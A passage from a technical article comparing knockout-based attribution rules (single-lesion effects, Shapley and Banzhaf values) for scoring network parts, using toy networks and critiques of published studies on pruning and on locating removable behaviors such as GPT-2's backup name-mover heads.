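Whether the zeros are errors depends on the network. If a classifier really stops working when a tenth of its filters are missing, the zeros are nearly right, and the exact Shapley value also comes almost entirely from contexts close to the intact network. Even then, some of the accuracy might go uncredited. Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold as 20 percent accuracy in one appendix and 10 percent in another, against about 74 percent for the intact classifier, so the missing share could be as much as about a quarter. A filter that helps only in a badly damaged network would lose the most credit. The confidence intervals don't show this loss because the algorithm averages in the zeros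 as if it had measured them.

A context with 1,000 filters missing is also very different from a single lesion. For four image classes, Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the filters with the highest truncated scores did more damage than removing those with the highest single-lesion effects.

### Leaving the rest of the network intact

Other estimators restrict which parts can be removed. Ancona and colleagues treat the units of one layer as the players and keep every other layer intact. With five samples per unit and 100 images, they scored a layer of a 15-million-weight image classifier in 4 to 22 seconds. Ghorbani and Zou object to scoring layers separately because the scores miss interactions between units in different layers.

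*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to whole transformer layers, scoring each one to decide how heavily to prune it. The method averages a layer's contribution over all combinations of the other layers in a window of three, five or seven neighboring layers around it. It keeps every layer outside the window intact, on the reasoning that a model with only a few scattered layers barely works, so measurements on it would distort the scores. With a window of five, scoring LLaMA-7B takes 512 combinations, 16 for each of its 32 layers. Because the windows overlap and the algorithm stores its results, only 464 distinct runs are needed.

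Two of the four rules are special cases of the formula. A window of one layer gives the single-lesion effect, because every other layer stays intact, and a window that covers the whole model gives the Shapley value. A window of five layers is much closer to the single-lesion effect. At most 4 of the other 31 layers are missing, and on average 2 are, compared with 15.5 under the Shapley value. The context with every other layer intact has a weight of 1/5, compared with 1/32 under the Shapley value.

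This is also an inference, since Sun and colleagues present the window as an approximation to the Shapley value. Their pseudocode supports the inference, because it keeps all layers outside the window intact in every run. The weight printed in their paper is the reciprocal of the Shapley weight, presumably by mistake. The fractions above assume the standard weight, but the contexts are the same with either one.

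Suppose the six parts were layers in the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, H, and the window covered three layers, shifted inward at the ends as Sun and colleagues do.

| Layer | Single-lesion effect | Window of three | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| H | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A3 does exactly what A1 does, yet it scores 0. Its window contains A2, A3 and B1, so A1 is always intact and compensates when A3 is removed. The window thus breaks the symmetry axiom, and the scores sum to 6 instead of 8. Whether a redundant layer gets credit depends on how near its substitutes are in the network. Sun and colleagues compared the window with another Shapley estimator by the quality of the pruned models each produced, which doesn't show how close either estimator comes to the exact values.

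Another way to save runs is to ignore interactions among three or more parts. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation to score the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 school mathematics problems. Such an approximation can leave out part of a score, as it does for the A parts. Each of them adds 6 alone, and each pair has an interaction of −6, which its two members share equally, so A1 scores 6 − 3 − 3 = 0. This omits 2, A1's third of the three-way interaction. Starting the approximation from the intact network and removing parts also gives 0, because losing one or two A parts does no harm. Without the higher interactions, Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same.

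### Estimating a lesion without making it

Measuring single-lesion effects takes only n + 1 runs, but that is still a lot for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradients can be used to estimate these effects with far fewer runs. The gradient of the loss with respect to a part's output is the rate at which the loss changes when that output changes slightly. If the loss kept changing at this rate until the output reached zero, zeroing the part would change the loss by minus the output times the gradient. One forward pass and one backward pass, as in training, give this product for every part. A common version, the Taylor score, averages its absolute value over examples. These estimates are for removing a part from the otherwise intact network, and they are computed without actually removing it.

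The assumption of a constant rate can fail completely. Ancona and colleagues describe a network of four units that always correctly outputs the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10. One unit supplies half the sum of the numbers, two supply half their difference (one for each sign), and the fourth has no effect. The squared error is at its minimum of 0 for every input, so its gradient is also 0 and all four units get a Taylor score of 0. But zeroing the sum unit raises the average squared error to about 29, and zeroing either difference unit raises it to about 2.

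Ancona and colleagues use this example to argue for Shapley values, which meet their four conditions for a good score: the idle unit gets 0, the two difference units get equal scores, all three useful units get nonzero scores, and the sum unit gets the highest score. Single-lesion effects also meet all four conditions, but they were not among the four alternatives in that comparison. The example is therefore evidence for running the lesion instead of extrapolating from a gradient, but it doesn't help decide which contexts to average over.

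The Taylor score also takes an absolute value, so a part like H, which lowers the outcome by 2, looks as useful as a part that raises it by 2.

Another shortcut for language models measures only an attention head's direct effect on the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes the vector that each head adds to the residual stream at the end of the prompt and computes how strongly it favors one answer word over another. The paper ranks heads by how this score changes with the evidence in the prompt. The scores may differ from the effects of real interventions because later layers can respond nonlinearly, and the paper runs knockouts separately.

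### One sample for every part

The simplest way to estimate a part's Banzhaf value is to keep or remove every other part by a fair coin flip, run the network with and without the part, and average the difference over many such draws. *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the values of neurons this way, and also with biased coins, which give the weighted Banzhaf value. Each pair of runs is used for only one neuron, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

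Wang and Jia (2022) removed this factor in *Data Banzhaf*. They were scoring training examples, but their method works for any outcome function. The experimenter flips a coin for each part to decide whether it stays intact or is knocked out, runs the network, and repeats this many times. A part's score is the mean outcome of the runs in which it was intact minus the mean outcome of the runs in which it was knocked out. Every run therefore counts toward every part's score, and the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of n.

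The coin flips are independent, so the other parts are in the same mix of states in both groups of runs. The difference in means therefore estimates E₁ − E₀, the slope of F.

This shortcut doesn't work for Shapley values. If we drew sets for the six-part network with every size equally likely, as the Shapley value requires, the runs with H intact would tend to have more of the other parts intact too. The difference in means for H would then be about +1.13, even though H always lowers the outcome by 2.

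The slope derivation holds at every keep-probability, so the same method gives every part's weighted Banzhaf value at 0.9 from runs that keep each part with probability 0.9. Wang and Jia therefore go too far when they state that, among all the rules satisfying Shapley's axioms other than efficiency, only the Banzhaf value allows such an estimate. The method needs each part to be kept or removed independently, but the keep-probability doesn't have to be one half. The regression that Shah and colleagues fit to random knockouts shares runs among parts for the same reason.

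Sharing runs also adds noise, because the difference in means includes variation caused by the other parts. With 1,000 runs on the six-part network, separate pairs give A1's Banzhaf value a standard error of about 0.29, while shared runs reduce it to 0.17. For H, one pair gives the exact answer, but 1,000 shared runs still leave an error of about 0.17. Sharing is clearly better in large networks, because 1,000 runs on a network with 1,000 parts would not provide a pair for each part.

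### Are Banzhaf rankings more stable?

Wang and Jia studied how noise in the outcome itself affects attribution scores. In their setting, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S, which can vary between runs because training involves chance. They scored 20 images five times and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for single-lesion effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

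They also proved a theorem about pairs of items in which one beats the other by at least τ, on average, at every context size. The theorem gives the margin, which is the smallest error in v that could reverse their order, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors over all 2ⁿ sets. The margin is τ for single-lesion effects and 2^(n/2 − 1) × τ for Banzhaf values, the largest that any rule in the family can have. With six parts, the margins are τ for single lesions, 3.1τ for Shapley values and 4τ for Banzhaf values. With 32 parts, they are τ, about 21.5τ and 32,768τ. A single-lesion comparison uses only two outcomes, so a small total error can reverse it if all the error falls on those two. The Banzhaf value weights all sets equally, so its comparisons don't depend on so few outcomes.

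The theorem applies to any function v, including the outcome of a network with parts knocked out, but its guarantee is weaker there than the margins suggest. Its condition excludes many of the pairs that make attribution difficult. It doesn't cover A1 and B1, for example, because A1 beats B1 by 6 when all the other parts are out, and B1 beats A1 by 4 when all the others are intact. The size of the advantage also depends on how we measure error. If every outcome can be wrong by up to a fixed amount, the order can reverse once that amount reaches τ/2, whichever rule we use. The exponential margin applies to exact Banzhaf values, and an estimate from a few thousand runs adds sampling noise.

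The noise also has a different source, because knockouts involve no retraining. With a fixed replacement value and the same test examples, the same knockout gives essentially the same outcome every time. Single-lesion rankings, the least stable in Wang and Jia's experiments, are then repeatable, while sampled Shapley and Banzhaf rankings vary. v is noisy again when the test examples change between runs, as with the random batches of 128 images in *Neuron Shapley*, when the replacement value comes from another input chosen at random, or when the outcome is a game score.

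Nobody appears to have tested the stability result on the parts of a network. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues come closest, having estimated Banzhaf values for neurons, but they used them for pruning. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) offers a faster estimator but mainly tests it on the input features of decision trees. A direct test would score the same network several times, with new test examples and new random knockouts each time, and compare each rule's rankings across the repeats, using the same number of runs for every rule.

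## Choosing parts to prune

Pruning, the purpose for which Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues estimated Banzhaf values, makes a trained network smaller by deleting some of its parts. The smaller network needs less memory and, if whole filters, neurons or heads are gone, less arithmetic for each input. The person who prunes decides how many parts must go and wants the remaining ones to work as well as possible. The problem is to choose a set D of k parts so that

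v(N \ D)

is as high as possible. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, poses almost the same problem, except that the pruner also chooses the constant that replaces each deleted part.

Asiaee also proves that replacing a part's output with a constant gives exactly the same results as deleting the part, provided that the next step is linear. Each unit in the next layer adds a weighted sum of its inputs to a fixed bias, so the pruner can add a constant input's contribution to the bias and remove the part. With zero or mean knockouts, v(N \ D) is therefore the performance of the real pruned network, and one run measures it. But there are too many possible deletions to measure them all. The smallest model in Li and Subramani's study has 234 heads and MLP blocks, and there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to delete 40 of them.

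For k = 1, the single-lesion effect solves the problem exactly, because

v(N \ {i}) = v(N) − (single-lesion effect of i).

If only one part is deleted, deleting the part with the lowest effect leaves the highest outcome in any network. In the six-part network, that part is H, with an effect of −2, and deleting it raises the outcome from 8 to 10. If only part i stays, the outcome is v({i}), so the best part to keep is the one with the highest leave-one-in effect. If several parts are deleted and several stay, the right score for a part depends on which other parts are deleted.

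### Scoring once or after every deletion

The simplest procedure is one-shot pruning, which scores every part once in the original network and deletes the k parts with the lowest scores. The alternative is to delete one part, rescore the remaining parts, and repeat. The table shows the outcome in the six-part network after one to five deletions. Where parts tie under a rule, the entry lists every outcome the tie allows.

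| How the pruner chooses | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Single-lesion effect, one-shot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value, one-shot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Leave-one-in effect, one-shot | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value, one-shot | 10 | 6 or 10 | 6 or 10 | 4 or 6 | 0 or 6 |
| Single-lesion effect, recomputed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
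| Banzhaf value, recomputed | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

After H, two of the A parts can be deleted without loss, because the third still supplies the 6. The fourth deletion must lose something, because it leaves only two parts, too few to keep both an A part and the B pair. The A part contributes 6 and the B pair 4, so deleting a B part loses less.

One-shot single-lesion pruning goes wrong at that point. Each A part scored 0 because the other two were intact, so the pruner deletes all three, leaving B1 and B2 with an outcome of 4. Banzhaf values rank the parts in the same order (−2 for H, 1.5 for each A part, 2 for each B part) and lead to the same mistake. Leave-one-in effects lead to the opposite mistake, because neither B part contributes anything on its own. The pruner deletes both right after H, and the outcome falls to 6 when 10 is still possible. With four or five deletions, leave-one-in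 pruning gives the optimal result, because the few surviving parts are in nearly the same context in which their effects were measured. Shapley values rank H last and tie every A part with every B part, so the result depends on how the pruner breaks the ties.

Pruning by recomputed single-lesion effects is optimal at every size. After H, A1 and A2 are deleted, A3's effect has risen from 0 to 6, while deleting a B part loses only 4. The remaining B part then has an effect of 0 and is deleted next. Each recomputed effect is exactly the loss from deleting that part next, so the total loss after k deletions is the sum of the deleted parts' effects, each measured just before its deletion.

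Recomputing a different rule gives a different result. After H and A1 are gone, deleting A2 would lose nothing, but A2's Banzhaf value is 3 because the average includes contexts in which A3 is also missing. B1's value is 2, so the pruner deletes B1 instead and loses 4.

Deleting 40 of 234 parts one at a time, with rescoring after each deletion, takes 8,580 runs (234 for the first deletion, 233 for the second, and so on), while a one-shot ranking takes 235. Pruners often save runs by deleting several parts per round, but this can bring back the original error. With two deletions per round, the first round removes H and an A part. The other two A parts then both score 0, so the second round removes them together, and the outcome is 4 again.

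A one-shot score can also pick the right parts to keep at every size in this network, if it is the weighted Banzhaf value with p set to the share of parts that will stay. If two of the six parts will stay, p is 1/3. An A part then scores 2.67 and a B part 1.33, so the A parts survive. If four will stay, p is 2/3 and the scores are 0.67 and 2.67, so an A part goes. This works because p roughly describes the context in which the surviving parts will operate. The score is still an average over random contexts, so it isn't guaranteed to work in other networks.

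### A case that defeats recomputation

Suppose a network has three parts, P, Q and R. P and Q add 10 to the outcome together but nothing separately, and R adds 3 on its own. The full network's outcome is 13, and we can keep only one part.

Deleting R lowers performance by 3 and deleting P or Q lowers it by 10, so a pruner who follows single-lesion effects deletes R first. That is the best single deletion. But if only one part can stay, the pruner must then delete P or Q, and the other is worth nothing alone. Keeping R would have left 3. Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 5 for P, 5 for Q and 3 for R, so they also lead the pruner to delete R first. The weighted Banzhaf value at p = 1/3 still ranks P above R, though only by 3.33 to 3. Only the leave-one-in effect correctly keeps R, because it measures what each part is worth alone.

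A better score would not fix this, because the best pair to keep is P and Q, but the best single part to keep is R. Any method that deletes parts in a fixed order must fail at one of the two sizes. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) makes the same point about filters. If the best single filter to remove is number 5 and the best two to remove are numbers 2 and 7, no ranking can match both.

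A pruner can also start from an empty network and repeatedly add whichever part helps most. In the three-part network, this correctly picks R as the best single part. But adding P or Q next brings nothing, so the two-part network gives 3, when P and Q together would give 10. Addition works well for small final networks because it starts small, while deletion is good at handling parts that depend on each other, since all of them are present at the start. The pruner can try both methods and keep the better network, since checking each finished network takes one run.

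### Which rule wins under equal conditions

Most pruning studies compare a game-theoretic score with other kinds of scores. Two studies compare the attribution rules with one another on the same trained network, changing only the rule.

Adamczewski and colleagues scored the filters in two layers of LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, with 10 and 20 filters. For each size from one to five, they found the best set of filters to keep and the best set to remove. They measured the overlap between each ranking's choice and the best set by dividing the number of filters the two sets shared by the number in either. They then combined the five overlaps, giving larger sets more weight. They also built an "oracle" ranking, the fixed order that overlaps most with the best sets.

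| Task | Single-lesion effect | Shapley value from random orders | Exact Shapley value | Oracle ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 filters, which to keep | 0.702 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.874 |
| 10 filters, which to remove | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.944 | 1 |
| 20 filters, which to keep | 0.332 | 0.452 | not computed | 0.6 |
| 20 filters, which to remove | 0.33 | 0.372 | not computed | 0.74 |

Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that the exact Shapley ranking is closest to the oracle. In the smaller layer, that holds for removing filters, but the single-lesion ranking is slightly closer for keeping them. In the larger layer, the Shapley estimate from random orders beat single lesions on both tasks, by a wider margin for keeping one to five of the 20 filters. Those few filters are in a nearly empty layer, a context that single lesions never sample. For removal, a second Shapley estimate, fitted by regression,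 only tied with single lesions at 0.33.

The overlap measure is also a poor substitute for accuracy when parts are redundant. In the six-part network, deleting H and A1 leaves 10, and so does deleting H and A2. If the study lists the first set as the best, a ranking that picks the second gets an overlap of only 1/3. Adamczewski and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy after pruning these two layers by each ranking, and they didn't test recomputed single lesions. Two layers of one small network are also weak evidence for preferring one rule in general.

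Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues compared the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the weighted Banzhaf value, which they call the biased Banzhaf value, also on LeNet-5. They pruned only the fully connected part of the network, without retraining. To choose the keep-probability p, they randomly knocked out a fraction of all the neurons, then the same fraction of the remaining neurons, and looked for the fraction at which the output varied most. That fraction was 0.775, which leaves about 5 percent of the neurons after both steps. They set p to 1 − 0.775 = 0.225 and treated that share as the critical size of the pruned network.

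Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues found that the best rule depended on the pruning procedure. In one-shot pruning, the weighted Banzhaf value at 0.225 did best, the ordinary Banzhaf value did poorly, and the Shapley value fell between the weighted value and random selection. When they rescored the surviving neurons after each round of deletions, the weighted value did significantly worse than the ordinary Banzhaf and Shapley values. They suggest that contexts near the critical size are less informative about small pruning steps.

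This happens because one-shot pruning to 22.5 percent leaves each surviving neuron with about 22.5 percent of the others, as the weighted value assumes. Repeated pruning starts by removing a few neurons from a nearly full network, so the weighted value's assumption that most neurons are missing is false for most of the process.

At the critical size, accuracy was 0.585 with one-shot pruning, 0.871 with repeated pruning and 0.916 with repeated building, which starts from an empty network. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues did not include single-lesion effects, one-shot or recomputed, so we don't know whether recomputed single-lesion effects, which take the least compute of the recomputed scores, would have matched the others. They define v as accuracy on the test set, so if they used the same images for the scores and the final test, the accuracies are somewhat too high.

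The ranking of the rules changed again on other networks. On two small text classifiers, Shapley values beat Banzhaf values. On AlexNet, a larger image classifier with 51.6 percent accuracy before pruning, deleting the smallest weights worked slightly better than pruning by the game-theoretic scores. AlexNet was too large for them to score each neuron against the whole network, so they scored each layer separately with the other layers intact. They suspect that inaccurate estimates explain part of the result. *Pruning Neural Networks Using Cooperative Game Theory* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2024), the three-page conference version, lists AlexNet's dataset among the demonstrations of the method's effectiveness but omits the unfavorable comparison, which appears in the full paper.

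### Shapley values against weight sizes and gradients

Ancona and colleagues compared Shapley values with random selection and with four scores that take little compute: the total size of a unit's weights, how often its output is nonzero, the size of its gradient, and the Taylor score. None of the four is a knockout score, so the results support Shapley values over these scores but don't show whether Shapley values are better than single lesions.

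In their four-unit network, the Shapley values (0 for the idle unit, 6.25 for each difference unit and 37.5 for the sum unit) rank the units in the same order as the single-lesion effects. Deleting units in that order is optimal and gives average squared errors of 0, 2.1, 4.2 and 50 after one, two, three and four deletions.

Another of their tests shows why the sign of a score matters. They computed Shapley values for untrained networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, then deleted every unit with a negative value. The best pruned networks classified 50 percent of handwritten digits and 23 percent of small color photographs correctly, up from about 10 percent before pruning. Single-lesion effects also have a sign and could be used the same way, but the Taylor score can't identify harmful units.

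In the main experiments, Ancona and colleagues deleted the units in each layer of trained image classifiers one by one, in the order each score gave, and measured the average rise in loss over the whole sequence. On photographs, the rise was 0.31 for Shapley values, 0.47 for the best scores that take little compute, and 0.48 for random order. On pictures of clothing, it was 0.11 for Shapley values and 0.19 for the best score that takes little compute.

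They then pruned two classifiers without retraining, using only 100 examples to compute the scores. Pruning by Shapley values preserved the most accuracy at both pruning levels on both datasets. Random selection came second for light pruning of the photograph classifier but did badly on a dataset of 200 bird species.

These results come from a modified Shapley value. Ancona and colleagues noticed that some units helped a great deal on certain images and did harm on others, so their averages were near zero. To make such units less likely to be pruned, they ranked units by the average plus twice the standard deviation across images, and found that this gave significantly better results than the plain average. The change also moves the score further from the Shapley value, which they say they chose for its axioms.

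Knockout scores do have a clear advantage over some scores that take less compute. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, but it multiplies the variance of the unit's output by 100. Asiaee rescaled units in this way and pruned by variance. The sets of surviving units in networks that compute the same function overlapped by 0.35, about what chance would produce. With zero or mean knockouts, rescaling doesn't change any outcome v(S), so all four rules give the same scores.

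### Setting the pruning level of each layer in a language model

Sun and colleagues used Shapley values to decide how many weights to set to zero in each layer, rather than which layers to delete. They used their window-based scores, with v equal to 1 divided by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Their formula turns the scores into pruning levels that differ by 20 percentage points between the highest-scoring layer and the lowest. They tried three existing methods for choosing which weights to remove within each layer. One deletes the smallest weights, Wanda also takes into account how strongly the inputs activate a weight, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the lost ones.

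With 70 percent of the weights removed, the layer-specific pruning levels helped in every case. On LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning, switching from equal to layer-specific levels lowered perplexity from 70.84 to 34.95 for Wanda and from 18.42 to 15.10 for SparseGPT. With 50 percent removed, the switch helped Wanda and SparseGPT only slightly and sometimes hurt. For example, SparseGPT's perplexity on OPT-2.7B, another language model, rose from 12.06 to 12.98.

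The percentages printed with the 70 percent results are unreliable. The same improvement, 18.01 percent, appears in seven cells, but it matches the perplexities beside it in only one (SparseGPT on LLaMA-7B). Recomputing the other six from their perplexities gives improvements of 13.3 to 61.3 percent. Four of the six are about 36 percent or more, so the misprint mostly understates the gains. The perplexities may be sound, so they are a better source for the results than the percentages.

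Another weakness is that the results can depend on the size of the window. For OPT-6.7B pruned by weight size, windows of three, five and seven layers gave perplexities of 525, 308 and 662. Sun and colleagues report 308 in their main comparison and describe the method as robust to the window size, which is true for Wanda and SparseGPT but not in this case. They compared their levels with equal levels, two other ways of setting levels, and a different estimator of the Shapley value. They did not compare them with levels set by single-lesion effects, although a five-layer window comes close to measuring those effects.

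The knockout used for scoring can also differ from the pruning itself. Sun and colleagues score a layer by skipping it entirely, but the pruned model will still run the layer with some of its weights missing. In *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Marini (2026) instead keeps a knocked-out layer in place and deletes two of every four neighboring weights, a fixed pattern that current graphics processors support. The question is then which layers to prune this way and which to leave whole.

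Marini found that leaving two of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers unpruned reduced perplexity by about two-thirds, compared with pruning all 32 by weight size. Rankings from the matched knockout consistently gave better pruned models than rankings from skipping layers. Scoring each layer's attention and MLP components separately gave no particular improvement.

However, the comparison between the two knockouts was unequal. Sun and colleagues leave the weight of each context unclear, so Marini tried two formulas and used whichever worked better for each method. With 32 layers and a window of five, the formula for the matched knockout puts 87.5 percent of the total weight on the context in which every other layer is intact, so the score is very nearly the single-lesion effect of pruning the layer. The formula for skipped layers puts 87.5 percent on the opposite context, in which all four neighbors in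 the window are knocked out. The matched knockout also used 128 text samples, while skipping used 32. The matched knockout's better rankings could come from the knockout itself, the weights or the extra samples.

Still, the winning version measures the effect of pruning one layer while the others stay nearly as they are. That is close to what a pruner needs to know if most layers will be left whole. If most layers will be pruned, the pruner needs to know each layer's effect when the others are pruned too, which a single lesion can't measure.

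### Scores and outcomes that don't measure the task

Shapley values can be computed for any function of a set of parts, but they help with pruning only if that function reflects what the pruner wants to preserve. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes them from attention patterns, without knocking out any heads. For each head, it records which word position receives the most attention on each of 500 mathematics problems. The worth of a set of heads is the entropy of these positions, which measures how unpredictable they are together. A head that always attends most to the same position has zero entropy and scores low, even if the model can't work without it.

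The pairwise terms also seem to have the wrong sign. Bouchaffra's general formula defines the interaction between two heads as their joint entropy minus their two separate entropies, which is never positive. His pruning score subtracts half of this quantity instead of adding it. Two heads that always attend to the same positions therefore raise each other's scores, even though either could replace the other and redundant heads are normally among the safest to delete.

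Choosing which 20 percent of GPT-2's heads to delete by this score raised perplexity on the mathematics problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when the heads were chosen at random. When up to about 12 percent of the heads were deleted, random choice sometimes did better. The score therefore gives some information about which heads matter, but comparing it with random deletion can't show whether it is as informative as a simple knockout.

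Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, can also be a poor guide when pruning with a particular behavior in mind. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) deleted heads or neurons from GPT-2, chosen by weight size or at random, without retraining. They measured perplexity on simple stories and accuracy at finishing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The intact model had a perplexity of 11.5 and an accuracy of 94.8 percent.

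Judged by perplexity, deleting 30 percent of the neurons by weight size did less damage than deleting 30 percent of the heads at random (74.6 against 140.1). But the neuron-pruned model chose the right name only 17.7 percent of the time, against 36.4 percent for the head-pruned model, and both are worse than guessing. Deleting more neurons brought accuracy closer to chance, at 33.7 percent with half of them gone and 42.2 percent with 70 percent gone, while perplexity rose to almost 19,000. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the heads that copy the right name were all still in place after the first round of deletions but were now attending to the wrong name.

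The six-part network has the same problem on a small scale. If the pruner measured only the behavior worth 4 points, the best sets would keep B1 and B2 and delete the A parts first. No attribution rule can correct for measuring the wrong outcome, so a pruner who wants the network to keep several abilities has to include all of them in v, for example as a weighted sum, or check each one after pruning.

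### Pruning followed by retraining

So far, the remaining weights have stayed fixed. In practice, pruners often retrain (fine-tune) the smaller network for a while, so the result is the performance the remaining parts reach after they adapt, rather than v(N \ D). A part whose removal lowers performance at first may be easy to replace. If B2 could learn B1's function within a few training steps, deleting B1 would lower performance by 4 before retraining but not afterwards, and B1's single-lesion effect would be the wrong guide to whether to prune it.

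With enough data, retraining can remove most of the difference between pruning criteria. Ancona and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that random deletion matches the other criteria if retraining is long enough, and in their experiments the gap narrowed with more training data. Asiaee pruned neurons in the final block of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and gave every version the same retraining. All the criteria, including random selection, finished within 0.7 percentage points of the unpruned accuracy of 84.62 percent, and most finished slightly above it. This is a mild test because only the last block was pruned, and the choice of criterion may still matter when pruning is heavier.

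Adamczewski and colleagues also report their main compression results after retraining. They cut VGG-16, an image classifier, from 15 million parameters to 0.68 million, and its error rate on small photographs rose from 5.36 to 7.91 percent. In ResNet-50, a larger classifier, they removed 58 percent of the arithmetic, and the error on the ImageNet collection rose from 23.87 to 25.20 percent. Another method in the same comparison removed 55 percent with no increase in error. For their own method, they report the best of three Shapley estimates. They compare it with other published methods, but not with the single-lesion ranking from their smaller test. The results therefore show that the whole procedure works well, but not how much the Shapley value contributes.

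A pruner could make the rules match the goal again by defining v(S) as the outcome after retraining the parts in S. The single-lesion effect would again be exact for one deletion. But every run would then require retraining, and even 235 such runs could take more compute than the pruning saves. The usual compromise is to prune one layer, retrain briefly, and go on to the next, which Ancona and colleagues describe as more effective than pruning all the layers at once. Like recomputing scores, this lets each decision account for the damage already done. Knockout scores are worth computing mainly when retraining is impossible or data are scarce, as in the tests with 100 examples. When plenty of retraining will follow, random deletion with the same retraining is the first thing to try, because it takes no scoring runs and a more elaborate score is useful only if it gives better results.

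## Finding where a behavior can be removed

To remove one behavior from a network, we need to find parts whose loss ends that behavior and leaves the network's other abilities unchanged. The behavior might be a chatbot's refusal of certain requests, or the ability to copy text from earlier in a prompt. In pruning, the goal is instead to find parts that the network can lose without harm.

Suppose for now that the behavior is either present or absent. Then v(S) is 1 if the network shows the behavior with only the parts in S intact, and 0 if it doesn't. A cut set is a set D of parts whose joint knockout removes the behavior:

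v(N \ D) = 0.

Engineers also use the term "cut set" for a combination of component failures that brings down a system. A cut set is minimal if no smaller subset of it removes the behavior. In the six-part network, the behavior worth 6 points has one minimal cut set, {A1, A2, A3}, and the behavior worth 4 points has two, {B1} and {B2}.

A minimal cut set need not be the smallest one. If a behavior needs part X and at least one of Y and Z, then {X} and {Y, Z} are both minimal. When intact parts can only help the behavior, an experimenter can reduce a large cut set to a minimal one with one run per part. The experimenter restores the parts one at a time and knocks a part out again only if restoring it brings the behavior back. Finding the smallest cut set is much harder because it can require testing every set up to that size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and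 about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven. Scores for single parts are attractive because they seem to avoid this search.

### What a positive score proves

If intact parts can only help a yes-or-no behavior, every contribution is 0 or 1, and we can prove exactly what each score means.

| Rule | What a positive score proves | What a score of 0 proves |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | The part alone is a cut set | The part alone is not a cut set |
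| Leave-one-in effect | The part belongs to every cut set | The part cannot sustain the behavior alone |
| Shapley or Banzhaf value | The part belongs to some minimal cut set | The part belongs to no minimal cut set |

The single-lesion row follows from the definition, since v(N) − v(N \ {i}) is 1 only if knocking out part i removes the behavior. A part with a positive leave-one-in effect, such as each A part, can sustain the behavior alone, so the behavior survives any knockout that leaves that part intact. Leave-one-in is less useful for a large language model, which barely works when only a few scattered pieces remain.

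The last row needs a short proof. Shapley and Banzhaf values give every context a positive weight, so if part i has a positive value, switching it on switches on the behavior in at least one context. Let K be the other parts that are out in that context. Knocking out K leaves the behavior in place, but knocking out K and i together removes it, so K and i together form a cut set. We can shrink this set to a minimal one by putting parts back, and the minimal set must include i because knocking out only members of K never removes the behavior. Conversely, if i belongs to a minimal cut set, the behavior survives the loss of the other members and ends when i is knocked out too. So i contributes 1 in that context, and its value is positive.

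If removing a single part removes the behavior, no other part has a higher Shapley or Banzhaf value. The behavior is never present without that part, so the part contributes 1, the maximum, in every state of the network where the behavior is present. If removing the top-scoring part does not remove the behavior, removing any other single part will not either.

When removing any single part isn't enough to end a behavior, removing the highest-scoring parts can also fail. Suppose a behavior can use either of two routes, one that needs E1 and E2 and one that needs F1, F2 and F3. The Shapley values are 0.3 for each E part and about 0.13 for each F part. Removing the two highest scorers, E1 and E2, leaves the F route working, while removing E1 and F1 ends the behavior. You can't tell from the scores which parts share a route, so you can't tell which parts to remove together. The two networks with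 parts C1 to C4 had the same problem.

Rescoring after a knockout gives some of the missing information. With E1 knocked out, E2's score falls to 0 and each F part has a single-lesion effect of 1, so removing any one F part completes the cut set.

Real behaviors don't always meet the condition that intact parts can only help. In their game-playing network, Fakhar and Hilgetag found a few pairs of lesions in which the second restored performance that the first had disrupted. In such a network, adding a part to a cut set can bring the behavior back. A single-lesion effect shows what happens when only that part is removed, but not whether the behavior stays gone when other parts are removed too.

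### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of parts that can replace one another comes from the name task that Li and Janson used to compare kinds of knockout. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In 2023, researchers traced the heads involved by hand and found three primary "name-mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and eight backup heads that can do the same job.

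The outcome here is the margin, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an average margin of 2.57 in the intact model, then zeroed the heads separately and in groups.

| Heads knocked out | Sum of single-lesion effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
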